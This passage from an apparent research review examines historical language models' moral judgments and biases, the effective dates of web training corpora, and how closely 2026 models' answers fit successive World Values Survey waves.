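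Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM. Every example answer could contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Fifteen of the example dialogues copy speeches word for word from debates in the British Parliament between 1853 and 1864. This rule excludes modern vocabulary, but a modern model still partly influenced the content. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a language model helped choose the answers by ranking the candidates. The parliamentary answers also come from an assembly that women could not join or vote for.

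### Verdicts on spanking, marriage and the death penalty

The most detailed evidence of Talkie's moral judgments comes from twelve unfinished sentences that Yakura and colleagues gave it to complete. They started with about 420 old survey wordings and a second pool of 44 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They dropped questions of fact, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and questions that a reader in 1930 could not have understood. They also removed moral words from the sentences so that the model had to supply the judgment. Of the 41 items that passed, they chose twelve, eight of them from Gallup polls.

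The researchers had to change some wordings because Talkie interpreted them differently than a modern reader would. It treated "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as referring to childbirth, so they added "deliberately".

In Talkie's answers, spanking a child who misbehaves was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". The death penalty for murderers was also justifiable, because murder "cannot be too severely punished". Marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The last answer is as much a prediction as a moral judgment. Someone could think such marriages permissible and still expect them to fail in a hostile society, although the reason given makes that reading unlikely.

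The researchers selected these quotations from a larger set. For each sentence, they collected 25 randomly varied answers and one made up of the model's most probable words. The model gave a one-word verdict and then, in a separate step, a reason of at most twelve words. The researchers discarded incoherent, empty or circular answers. They picked one from the rest, favoring first the side that the model took most often and then answers that a person today could understand and guess. They did not edit the quotations.

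The chosen answer therefore usually matches the side the model took more often, but the reason given may be unusual, since hardly any reason appeared twice. The chosen answer can also hide that the model took both sides, as Talkie did on spanking and euthanasia. "Justifiable" is only one of the positions it took on spanking.

The paper is also inconsistent about which version of Talkie gave these answers. One appendix describes the historical model as having no instruction training, while another describes the system in the experiment as instruction-tuned. This matters because only the chat version learned from Claude's ratings.

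Talkie agreed with early Gallup polls on five of eight items. In a second count, Yakura and colleagues excluded abortion because Gallup's 1962 question asked about particular cases and Talkie's sentence is general, which left agreement on five of seven. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight items 36% of the time and at least five of seven 23% of the time, so neither count is strong evidence that Talkie matches the polls better than chance.

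More items would make the count steadier, but the polls would still be later than the text, since Gallup began polling in 1935 and the General Social Survey in 1972. If Talkie's output condemns something that most Americans accepted in 1955, opinion may have changed since 1930. A match is just as ambiguous, because a model that is wrong about opinion in 1930 could match opinion in 1955 by accident. Even the 1936 poll on working wives followed years of mass unemployment, which may have hardened opinion against a second earner. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat agreement as evidence about the model's voice and don't present it as a test against the opinion of its own period.

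They used the sentences in a randomized trial with 240 people in the United States and Britain. About half talked to Talkie and half to GPT-5.5, and everyone tried to guess how their model would complete four of the sentences. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Both groups initially rated the past higher, by 0.80 points in the Talkie group and 0.61 in the GPT-5.5 group. Afterward, the gap had vanished in the Talkie group (today was ahead by 0.07) but was still 0.54 in the GPT-5.5 group. The change came entirely from lower ratings of the past. The trial shows that such a model can change people's picture of history, at least for a few minutes, but it doesn't show that the new picture is more accurate. Participants had read opinions about race, sex and punishment, chosen because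 they were contested, and then answered a question about kindness and honesty. They also knew that they were talking to a historical model. Yakura and colleagues suggest repeating the trial with a matched modern model, and Talkie's twin would be suitable.

### One model, many decades

A cutoff of 1930 sets only the latest date of the training text. The historian who tested Talkie asked it who the president of the United States was. One answer was Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Another was James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him, which would place the conversation in the winter of 1860–61. The historian then asked 100 separate copies what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860.

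Talkie is a blend, as the term is used here. Its answer on women in high political office, one of the twelve items, may reflect the 1920s, when American women could vote everywhere, or the 1850s, when they could vote in no state. The wording of a request can favor one period. When asked for a poem, Talkie wrote something close to the 1920s if the prompt sounded modern, and more traditional rhymes if the prompt used an older style. Its divided answers on spanking could come from disagreement within one decade or from a change between decades, and the 25 answers alone don't show which. Putting different dates into the sentence and checking whether the answers change would help distinguish the two.

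TypewriterLM mixes word meanings from different periods. It described a "train" as cars behind a locomotive, but a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. Luo and colleagues regard these examples as preliminary.

The range of Lüshi-1840 ends earlier than intended. Liu tested the model on a chronicle that historians compiled after the cutoff, measuring how poorly it predicted the passages on each year compared with a modern model. The relative difficulty was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But it was already higher for events in the 1820s and 1830s, because the court records that make up much of the later training text end in 1820, and officials compiled those of the next reign only in 1856. Liu concludes that the boundary lies nearer 1820. This is the model's *effective cutoff*, the date that best fits its knowledge of a given source.

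The same delay probably affects every historical model to some degree. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so a corpus that stops in 1930 contains a much smaller share of what people of that time would eventually write about the 1920s than about the 1880s. An opinion that was new in 1929 may appear in the corpus only a few times.

### Prejudice in the output

One Polish model wrote its hostile newspaper column about Jewish tavern-keepers in response to a prompt that named the subject. The largest model answered the same prompt in the style of population statistics and invented the numbers. It gave a figure of 700,000 for foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 for Jews in the whole province.

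To see what happens without such a prompt, Kocur generated 2,577 continuations of neutral openings. Of these, 320 (about 12%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. That would be roughly 1% of all continuations, but with only three cases the true rate could easily be several times lower or higher. Scores from modern models didn't narrow this range. When five of them scored an earlier set of such passages by the same written criterion, the highest rate of prejudice was more than six times the lowest.

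Kocur decided against removing this behavior. Polish print of the period contained a great deal of antisemitic, nationalist, colonial and misogynist writing, so a model that reproduces it has learned what it was supposed to. A cleaned-up model would be less useful for studying that writing. In this view, the risk depends largely on who uses the model and how. Researchers who download it with documentation know what to expect, but a member of the public might get the same sentences from a chatbot without warning. *Wieszcz-XIX* therefore advises against opening the models to the public without a filter and a clear explanation.

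The argument is convincing for research, but it depends on the model reproducing the right proportions as well as the right content. A historian who wants to know how common such hostility was in the press can't learn it from a model whose rate is so uncertain, and would do better to count examples in the newspapers.

The Ranke-4B team plans to release its models under a framework for responsible access, while Talkie is freely available for download with a notice that its output may offend. Liu warns that Lüshi-1840 reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

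### Stand-ins for people of the past

In 2024 the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed using historical models as simulated participants, to approximate how people from the past would have responded in a study. Researchers can ask a model questions that nobody asked at the time, which they can't do with letters and diaries. A model trained without later text also has no hindsight to suppress, unlike a modern model told to play a person from the past. Göttlich and colleagues hope that such models will extend measures of attitudes to times before surveys, "in a rigorous and quantifiable way".

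The main objection is that the models reproduce published authors. When the historian asked 70 copies of Talkie about their age, profession and home, the personas they produced were overwhelmingly male, and a surprising number lived in London. Their professions included physician, journalist and gentleman. This resembles the people who published in English in the 19th century far more than a cross-section of any population. Survival and digitization also filter the texts available for training. Digitization alone can narrow a corpus a great deal. For example, nearly four fifths of the Polish corpus comes from a single library in Kraków. Göttlich and colleagues report a further criticism from a researcher named Ahmad, that some languages dominate others.

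A pollster can correct for too many physicians in a sample by giving the other respondents more weight. Talkie is hard to correct this way. It can be told to answer as a mill worker, but much of its information about mill workers comes from what physicians, journalists and gentlemen wrote about them. The historian suggests building characters from court testimony, parish registers, account books and inventories of dead people's possessions, which record many people who never published anything. TypewriterLM's corpus already includes proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, but they make up only 0.07% of the text. Such records also show what people owned, or said when accused, more often than what they thought about divorce.

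The objection's importance depends on the question. Published authors are the right population for studying which arguments against working wives were in print in 1930, and a researcher can use a model trained on millions of their pages to get ideas about where to look. To estimate what share of the public agreed with those arguments, the researcher would also need polls from the period, and there are none.

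Some checks don't require polls. Yakura and colleagues suggest further training a model on one person's writings up to a certain date, then testing it on what that person wrote afterward. Success would show that a model can extend a writer's views to new questions, but the test couldn't be run for a mill worker who left no writings.

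## The dates of the text in web training corpora

Developers of historical models try to date every book they use. Most other language models learn largely from web pages, and their developers usually know when a page was downloaded but not when it was written. A corpus gathered in 2024 may therefore consist mostly of older text, with a mix of dates that nobody chose.

### Three dates for one page

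Most developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008. Roughly once a month, its crawling software visits a large number of public pages and saves copies. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds more than 300 billion pages. It omits pages that require a login, so much of social media is missing, along with the moral arguments people have there.

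Suppose a blogger wrote in 2004 that a married woman with a job takes it from a man who needs it, and Common Crawl saved the post in 2024. The argument itself goes back at least to the 1930s. A historian who quoted the argument in 2004 to criticize it would produce a page with the same three dates but a different moral outlook.

Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026), in *DHPLT*, sorted web text in 41 languages into periods by crawl date, and they caution that this date is only an upper limit. A text that a crawler saved in 2015 can't date from 2016, but it may date from 2001. Publication dates are little help, because a page published in 2024 may also contain text from 2001. Most pages don't have one anyway. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl carry a publication date in their code, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*

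Each crawl also revisits many pages already in the archive. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, including 0.7 billion at addresses the crawler had never visited. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages, including 479 million at new addresses. Revisits thus made up about 67% of the August crawl and 77% of the June crawl, and the text at new addresses may also be old.

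Crawl dates still carry some information. In the sample that Fedorova and colleagues took from 2011–2015, the words closest in use to "AI" concerned characters in video games, and in the 2024 sample they concerned ChatGPT and similar systems. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each crawl year of three widely used corpora (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC) and measured how well it predicted text from the other years. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is

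ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This drop in performance was smallest for neighboring years and grew with the distance between them. It grew faster when a model predicted text from after its training year than from before it. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found a similar pattern. Among models trained on crawls from 2013, 2016 and 2020, those trained on later crawls were worse at predicting news from 2011.

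Some of the change between crawls comes from how the crawler selects pages. The sharpest shift in all three corpora came in 2017, when Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the web's million most popular sites. The number of distinct sites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. Anyone comparing moral language in the crawls of 2016 and 2018 could mistake the effect of this expansion for a change in opinion.

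### The age of C4

C4 is an English corpus of 156 billion tokens, made from the April 2019 crawl. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) dated a random sample of one million of its web addresses by looking up when the Internet Archive had first recorded each one. By this measure, 92% dated from 2011 to 2019. The rest formed a long tail, with a noticeable amount of text from 10 to 20 years before the crawl.

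This method can make a page look too new, because the Internet Archive sometimes first records a page many months after its creation. It can also make text look too old, since an address first recorded in 2005 may have had entirely different text by 2019. The archive had also recorded only about 65% of C4's addresses. If the 92% applies only to those, the true share from 2011–2019 could be anywhere from 60% (if every unrecorded address were older) to 95% (if none were).

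A larger problem is that a web address can't be older than the web. A sermon from 1850 that someone posted in 2012 counts as text from 2012. C4 certainly contains old documents with new addresses. Its largest source of text was Google's patent search, which includes paper patents that software scanned and then translated into English. Patents contain few moral judgments, but the same error affects every old book or newspaper on the web. The 92% is therefore an estimate of the age of C4's pages, and the writing on them is older by an unknown amount.

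### Dating a model by its Wikipedia pages

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested finished models to infer the dates of their training text. They used Wikipedia because its pages change constantly and every version has an exact date. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited pages, covering April 2016 to April 2023, then measured how well a model predicted each version.

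They measured surprise by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. If a model's corpus contained many copies of a city's page from 2019 and one from 2023, the model will have learned the 2019 wording, including the name of that year's mayor, and will have a higher perplexity on the 2023 version.

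For each month, the researchers averaged the perplexities of all the pages, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%. They then rescaled the averages so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average is 12.0 for the 2017 versions, 11.0 for the 2019 versions and 11.6 for the 2023 versions. The rescaled values are 1, 0 and 0.6, and the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is 2019.

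The method gave the expected date for models trained on the Pile, a corpus that includes Wikipedia as of March 2020 and counts it three times. These models best fit the versions of Wikipedia from that month. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens that includes Wikipedia as of March 20, 2023, but the model trained on it best fit the versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

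To find the reason, Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama for copies of the same pages. They counted a document as a copy if it differed from some monthly version in at most a fifth of its characters, and assigned it to the month of the closest version. Over 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023.

The official Wikipedia file makes up only 2% of RedPajama, while C4 and five crawls from 2019 to 2023 make up 87%. Those crawls contain many versions of Wikipedia text, some from as early as 2016, and often include the older versions several times. The official file usually has each page once. Most of the copies date from around mid-2019, and the model fit text from that period best. The 80% figure is for heavily edited pages, which websites probably copy more often than others, so the share for Wikipedia as a whole may be lower.

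Newer models show an even wider gap. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeats the Wikipedia test and adds one based on verb tense. The added test gives each model openings such as "In 2015 there" and compares the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the past tense is no longer more likely counts as the model's present.

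| Model | Stated cutoff | Best-fitting Wikipedia version | Present year by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B (trained on the Pile) | 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| RedPajama 7B | 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 7B | 2023 | early 2020 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Across 13 models, the verb test's estimates differed from the stated cutoff by 0.85 years on average, and the Wikipedia test's by 2.71 years. OLMo 2 7B uses verbs as if the year were 2024, but it best predicts Wikipedia text as of September 2018. One model can thus have several dates, depending on the test. A cruder method, counting which year most often follows the word "In", gives 2008 for the first stage of OLMo 2's pretraining text. But people write about past years, so this doesn't mean that most of the text is that old.

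Neither test measures moral judgments, and Wikipedia is an unusual source because its editors replace old text. Moral writing accumulates, as news does. An essay against same-sex marriage from 2005 can stay online beside a later one in favor. When Cheng and colleagues tested the Pile models on *New York Times* articles, perplexity rose only in early 2020, when the Pile's crawls end. A best fit in mid-2019 on Wikipedia is therefore not evidence that a model has the values of mid-2019, but it does show that old text can outweigh new text even when the developer deliberately added the new text.

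### Copies, repeated crawls and filters

Repeated crawling favors text that has been online for a long time. A page from 2018 can appear in all five of RedPajama's crawls, while a page from late 2022 can appear only in the last. Weber and colleagues removed duplicates within each crawl separately, so the older page could appear in the dataset five times.

Removing duplicates is also hard. In RedPajama's crawl data, Cheng and colleagues found the same page about the actor Adam Sandler ten times. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, excludes Wikipedia's own site but still contains two versions of the Wikipedia page on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their reference numbers. Because of copies on other sites, a model trained on RefinedWeb alone had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020.

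Successfully removing duplicates can also make a corpus older. The Pile included Wikipedia three times to give it more weight. A cleaned version of the Pile lost the extra copies, and the model trained on it fit an earlier date than the one trained on the original. The effective date of a corpus therefore depends on which texts its developers repeat as well as which they collect.

Filtering changes the mix again. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, notes that developers discard most crawled pages as low in quality. RedPajama's developers used a program to score how closely each page resembled the pages that Wikipedia cites, and dropped those with low scores. Thomas and colleagues found that average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline hardly changed from one crawl year to the next, so filtering probably doesn't explain why the crawls differ.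 But because this comparison uses crawl dates, filtering could still remove less of the older writing than the newer writing within every crawl.

A filter that doesn't select text by date may also affect how dated a model's values are. C4 excludes every page with a word from a list of terms considered obscene, and Dodge and colleagues found that this rule removed a disproportionate amount of text about LGBTQ+ identities. Opinion about these identities has changed quickly, so if the rule removed much of the recent discussion, older text would have more influence on what a model learns about them. This is only a possibility, because the researchers did not date the removed pages.

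According to Thomas and colleagues, corpus builders choose their mixtures by subject and quality without directly considering the age of the text. The researchers compared models trained on all earlier crawls with models trained on only the last five years of crawls. The models trained on recent text usually predicted the following year's web pages and medical abstracts better, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. The researchers recommend sampling older text less often while keeping some of it. A developer who followed this advice, or who continued training a finished model on newer crawls, might also shift the model's moral outlook toward recent years, even though the aim was better prediction.

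### Mean age and median age

A single figure for the age of a corpus can mislead. The following shares are invented, and the ages are as of 2026.

| Year of writing | Share of the corpus | Age | Share × age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2022 | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 2018 | 30% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 2012 | 20% | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2000 | 5% | 26 | 1.3 |

The last column sums to the mean age, 7.7 years. The median age is 8 years, because 45% of the text is from after 2018 and 75% is from 2018 or later.

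Now the developer adds public-domain books from 1890, which are 136 years old, in an amount equal to a tenth of the original corpus:

new mean age = (7.7 + 0.1 × 136) / 1.1 = 19.4 years

The mean has more than doubled, but the median is still 8 years because 41% of the enlarged corpus is newer than 2018 and 68% is from 2018 or later. Finer dates would show a small rise in the median. If the text labeled 2018 were spread evenly over ages 6 to 10, enlarging the corpus would raise the median from 6.7 to 7.3 years.

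Developers can easily make such an addition. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library. They hold 242 billion tokens, more than C4 contains. The team could date about two thirds of the full collection of nearly 1.1 million volumes. About 60% of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and 37% from 1880 to 1910 alone. Periodicals are among the undated volumes because they have the same kind of catalog entry that probably let later text into TypewriterLM. If a developer added all 242 billion tokens to a corpus of RedPajama's size with the invented ages above, and the books were from 1890 on average, the mean age would be 29 years. The median would still fall in 2018.

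In the first example, a mean age of 19.4 years corresponds to about 2007, a year from which the corpus has no text. The median better describes the typical passage, but it doesn't show that the corpus includes old books. Neither figure predicts a model's answer to a moral question, which depends on the passages about that subject. If old books discussed a wife's duty to obey her husband ten times as often per page as web text does, and the corpus had a tenth as much book text as web text, the books would supply half the passages on that subject and none on online privacy.

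### Text written by models

AI writes or edits a growing share of the web. In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran them through a program that detects AI writing. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the share was 35%.

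Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a higher figure from the firm Graphite, which found that AI-written and human-written articles had been roughly equal in number since November 2024. Graphite counted only articles and used a different detector, so the two results are compatible.

The Pew figures also give a rough idea of the age of a current crawl. If 35% of all pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of older pages, about the rate it reached on crawls from before the release, then the share of newer pages, x, satisfies 0.35x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.10, so x is about 26%. Nearly three quarters of the pages in a crawl from July 2026 would then be more than three and a half years old. The 35% is the least certain of these figures because it comes from pages with a date, which are not a random subset of the web. If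 the true rate were 20%, newer pages would make up nearly half of the crawl.

A machine-written page can be newer than the ideas in it. A model whose training data ended in 2023 may write a page in 2026. That page then enters the next corpus as recent text, although its judgments come from the older data and the model's post-training. A developer who favored recent pages to keep a model up to date would include more of these pages.

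The amount of AI-generated text varies by type of site. In crawls from 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI, compared with about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, so a corpus built mainly from university and government sites would contain less of it. Filtering does not remove all of it. Thomas and colleagues found that the estimated probability of AI authorship rose sharply after 2022 in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, two datasets limited to text that passed their developers' filters.

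### Corpora that nobody outside can date

All of this evidence comes from corpora that researchers can inspect or from models whose output probabilities they can measure. Weber and colleagues write that most reports on leading models give few or no details about the pretraining data, including those on models with downloadable weights such as Meta's LLaMA. For the models most people use, outsiders don't know what share of the text comes from each decade, and a published knowledge cutoff gives only the latest date. Outsiders also don't know how many scanned books or newspaper archives the developers added, how often they repeated each source, or how much training text they generated with other models.

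The Wikipedia test doesn't require access to the corpus, so Cheng and colleagues also applied it to three models with undisclosed training data. Llama 2 and Mistral had effective cutoffs well before their stated ones, while Google's Gemma fit Wikipedia versions from around 2021. The researchers kept these results out of their main findings because they could not check them against the training data. The test does need the probability a model assigns to each word of a supplied text, which many commercial services don't provide. Researchers can still compare answers from those services' models with dated opinion surveys. But if an answer matches the opinion of an earlier decade, they can't check whether old text in the corpus is the cause.

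## Dating four 2026 models against the World Values Survey

Outsiders can date a commercial model by asking it questions from a long-running survey and checking which year's results its answers fit best. In September 2026, Daryani and colleagues reported testing Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 this way. On average, the models' descriptions of countries fit surveys 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Some of this apparent lag may come from the method, which cannot detect when a model is ahead of the latest survey.

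### Turning survey answers into a position

The researchers used waves 4 to 7 of the World Values Survey, conducted from about 1999 to 2023. To see how opinion had changed, they needed data from at least three waves per country, including the seventh. Forty countries qualified, 14 of them with data from all four waves.

They summarized each country's answers as a point on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart that social scientists use to compare cultures. Its secular axis runs from traditional to secular values, and its self-expression axis runs from a concern with economic and physical security to tolerance and political participation. A country's position depends on ten survey indicators, one of which is a list of qualities that children can learn at home. Four of those qualities count separately, which makes 13 components.

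| Axis | Components |
|---|---|
| Secular | Importance of God; national pride; whether more respect for authority would be good; whether abortion is justifiable; importance of independence, determination, religious faith and obedience in children |
| Self-expression | Happiness; trust in other people; signing petitions; whether homosexuality is justifiable; free speech and political participation as national goals, against order and stable prices |

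Because the components have different scales, the researchers converted each one to a standard score:

score = ± (country's average − average of all respondents) / standard deviation

The sign of a score depends on which end of the axis a high answer favors. Respondents rated homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The average answer was 3.58, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers were, was 3.21. A country with an average of 5.19 would score +0.50. A country's position on an axis is the average of its scores on that axis's components.

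The typical country lies 0.40 units from the center of the map, so an error of 0.1 is modest when comparing countries but not when comparing years. A country counted as having moved if it shifted by at least 0.13 units per decade, and 36 of the 40 did.

To put the models on the same map, the researchers asked for *stated distributions*, in which a model writes what percentage of a population would choose each answer. In one prompt, they asked the model to consider adults living in Argentina in 2017 and give a probability for each of the ten ratings of homosexuality. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results gives an average that can go into the formula above. They asked every question ten times and averaged the answers. Stated distributions also work with commercial services that don't reveal word probabilities.

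Each question came in three versions. One referred only to "a population of adults", another named the country, and the third named both the country and the year of a survey. The version with a country but no year gives the implicit anchor, because the model has to supply the period itself.

### The nearest wave

Suppose an invented country took part in the World Values Survey in 2005, 2012 and 2019, and moved steadily toward secular and self-expression values. A model is asked about the country without being given a year, and its answers place the country at −0.14 on the secular axis and 0.06 on the self-expression axis.

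| | Secular axis | Self-expression axis | Distance from the model's point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 2005 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.171 |
| Survey of 2012 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.102 |
| Survey of 2019 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.108 |

The distances are straight lines on the map. For 2019, the calculation is

distance = √[(−0.14 + 0.04)² + (0.06 − 0.02)²] = √0.0116 = 0.108

The 2012 survey is nearest to the model's point, so the implicit anchor is 2012 and the model counts as seven years behind. The anchor doesn't show that 2019 fits almost equally well, or that the model's point lies beyond every survey on the self-expression axis.

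Anchors can also fall only on survey years. Canada's surveys in the study date from 2000, 2006 and 2020, so a model's description of Canada can be dated only as 0, 14 or 20 years behind.

### Anchors of the four models

Daryani and colleagues calculated anchors for the 36 countries that had moved. The other figures in the table cover all 40 countries, except in the last two rows, which cover the ten countries that moved in a clear direction and the six that turned back.

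| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3.6-Plus | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average anchor, years behind the latest survey | 4.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| The same, in waves | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Countries that fit the latest wave best | 56% | 58% | 42% | 36% |
| Average distance from the latest survey | 0.153 | 0.238 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| Average offset on the secular axis | −0.047 | +0.067 | −0.046 | −0.049 |
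| Average offset on the self-expression axis | 0.000 | +0.118 | +0.085 | +0.043 |
| Share of real movement reproduced (median) | 56% | 68% | 58% | 45% |
| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All four models described present-day countries fairly well, with average errors far below the 0.40 units that separate a typical country from the center. Accuracy varied more by country than by model. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

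Models with more recent anchors did not consistently give more accurate descriptions. Qwen had one of the most recent average anchors but the largest errors, while Claude had the oldest anchors and the second-smallest errors.

The results also seem to contradict each other, because every model fit the latest wave best when the researchers averaged the distances over all 36 countries. Gemini's average distance was 0.155 from the latest wave, 0.186 from the one before and 0.226 from the one before that. This happens because large differences affect an average more, while a count of countries gives each country the same weight. Suppose a model's distances from the latest wave are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20 in three invented countries, and its distances from the previous wave are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.18. The latest wave is closer on average, at 0.17 compared with 0.22, although the previous one is closer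 in two of the three countries.

Claude's descriptions fit the latest wave and the previous one about equally well, with average distances of 0.180 and 0.184.

### Change over time

When a prompt named the year, the models moved countries in roughly the right direction but not far enough. In the ten countries with a clear direction of change, the typical movement was between 45% and 68% of the real one, which is an example of temporal flattening. But every model moved the four countries that had barely changed farther than the surveys did. The models seem to apply a moderate amount of modernization everywhere and adjust too little for each country.

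The researchers also tested whether the models placed each country's changes in the right period. They shuffled each model's changes between surveys, so that its change for 2005–2012 might be compared with the country's real change for 2012–2017. If the model's timing was right, shuffling should make the match worse. Shuffling worsened the match for Gemini in every version of the test. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the result depended on which countries the researchers included. For Qwen, shuffling made no clear difference, even though its changes were the largest.

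Saha and colleagues also found flattening in single questions, using six other models and a second data source, the International Social Survey Programme. They measured the difference between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Where real opinion moved by at least 0.20, the typical model reproduced 26% to 40% of the change. That range excludes the 10% to 33% of cases in which a model gave identical figures for both years. Where opinion hardly moved, the models still reported a noticeable change in about a third of cases.

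Flattening was worse for politics than for family life. Where opinion had changed a lot, the models were reasonably accurate for both years in 40% of cases about the family and 17% of cases about democracy and political engagement. Democracy was among the topics they handled most accurately when opinion was stable. For large changes in the World Values Survey, the models also got both years right more often for Western countries (35% of cases) than for the Middle East and North Africa (16%). For stable opinions, accuracy was about equal in the two regions.

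Daryani and colleagues found that naming the latest survey year in the prompt, instead of giving no year, changed each model's average error by less than 0.01. They point out that "now" and a recent year refer to roughly the same period, so a large improvement was unlikely. Still, the result shows that a user can't remove the apparent lag by adding a date to the prompt.

In the tests by Saha and colleagues, naming the older of two years reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 where opinion had changed by at least 0.20, and all six models improved. Where opinion had changed little, naming either year made the estimates slightly worse on average. The models thus contain some information about past opinion, but a date also shifts their estimates when opinion has barely changed.

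### Countries that turned back

In India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, opinion moved one way and then largely back. Daryani and colleagues confirmed each reversal with a separately constructed index of values, and dropped Vietnam because the index showed no reversal there. They then checked whether each of the four models reversed at the same survey as opinion did in each country, a total of 24 cases.

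A model's path had to turn by at least 120 degrees, where 0 means going straight on and 180 means going straight back, and its steps before and after the turn had to be at least half as long as the real ones. Seven cases had a sharp enough turn, and four of those also had long enough steps: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned by 150 degrees at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance. GPT-5.5's path for South Korea turned by only 2 degrees, while actual opinion turned by 129.

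Even the four successes may be luck. If a model's steps pointed in random directions, a third of its turns would exceed 120 degrees, or eight of the 24 cases. Twelve of the 24 were long enough, so chance alone would produce about four successes. This comparison is rough because real models don't move at random, but it gives no reason to think that the models have learned these reversals.

A model that misses a reversal in opinion can make a society's history look like steady progress in one direction. It would also be a poor guide to a country where opinion is now reversing.

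### A study that found the latest wave closest

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had earlier compared models with waves 5, 6 and 7 and found the best match at the latest wave. They used 75 questions that all three waves share, and scored each model against each country with a formula:

alignment = average over all questions of [1 − D / (N − 1)]

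N is the number of possible answers. D is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of places responses would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of people choose the four answers to a question, and a model outputs the percentages 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The running totals are 20, 50 and 80 for the people and 10, 30 and 60 for the model. They differ by 10, 20 and 20 points, so D is 0.5 and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. A perfect match gives 1.

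This finding is compatible with models matching older waves best in some countries, because Liu and colleagues averaged over countries, and the averages of Daryani, Bogen and Daepp also favored the latest wave. But the way Liu and colleagues selected countries weakens the evidence. For the comparison over time, they kept only countries that each model matched about as well as the average of all countries' opinions did, which left five to eight per model. They selected these countries using wave 7 data, so a country was more likely to be kept if its match with a model happened to be unusually good in that wave. Its match with earlier waves would tend to be worse for that reason alone.

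The prompt also named no country and asked for a distribution based on "how humans may respond". A model may answer such a question with something like the opinion of a secular, affluent society. If the selected countries have been moving toward that opinion, their latest survey will be the closest match, even if the model's answers are decades ahead of all of them. A best match at the last available wave therefore shows only that the model's answers are not clearly older than that wave.

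Liu and colleagues suggest that recent human raters may have pulled the models toward present opinion, but their experiment did not test causes.

### Errors that look like lag

The last wave limits the study of anchors in the same way. If a model's point for a country lies beyond the latest survey, that survey is still the nearest, so the lag counts as zero. If the point falls far enough short, the lag is positive. Errors can therefore raise the average lag but never lower it. Daryani and colleagues report that the margins of error of all four average lags exclude zero, but that is nearly guaranteed because a lag can't be negative.

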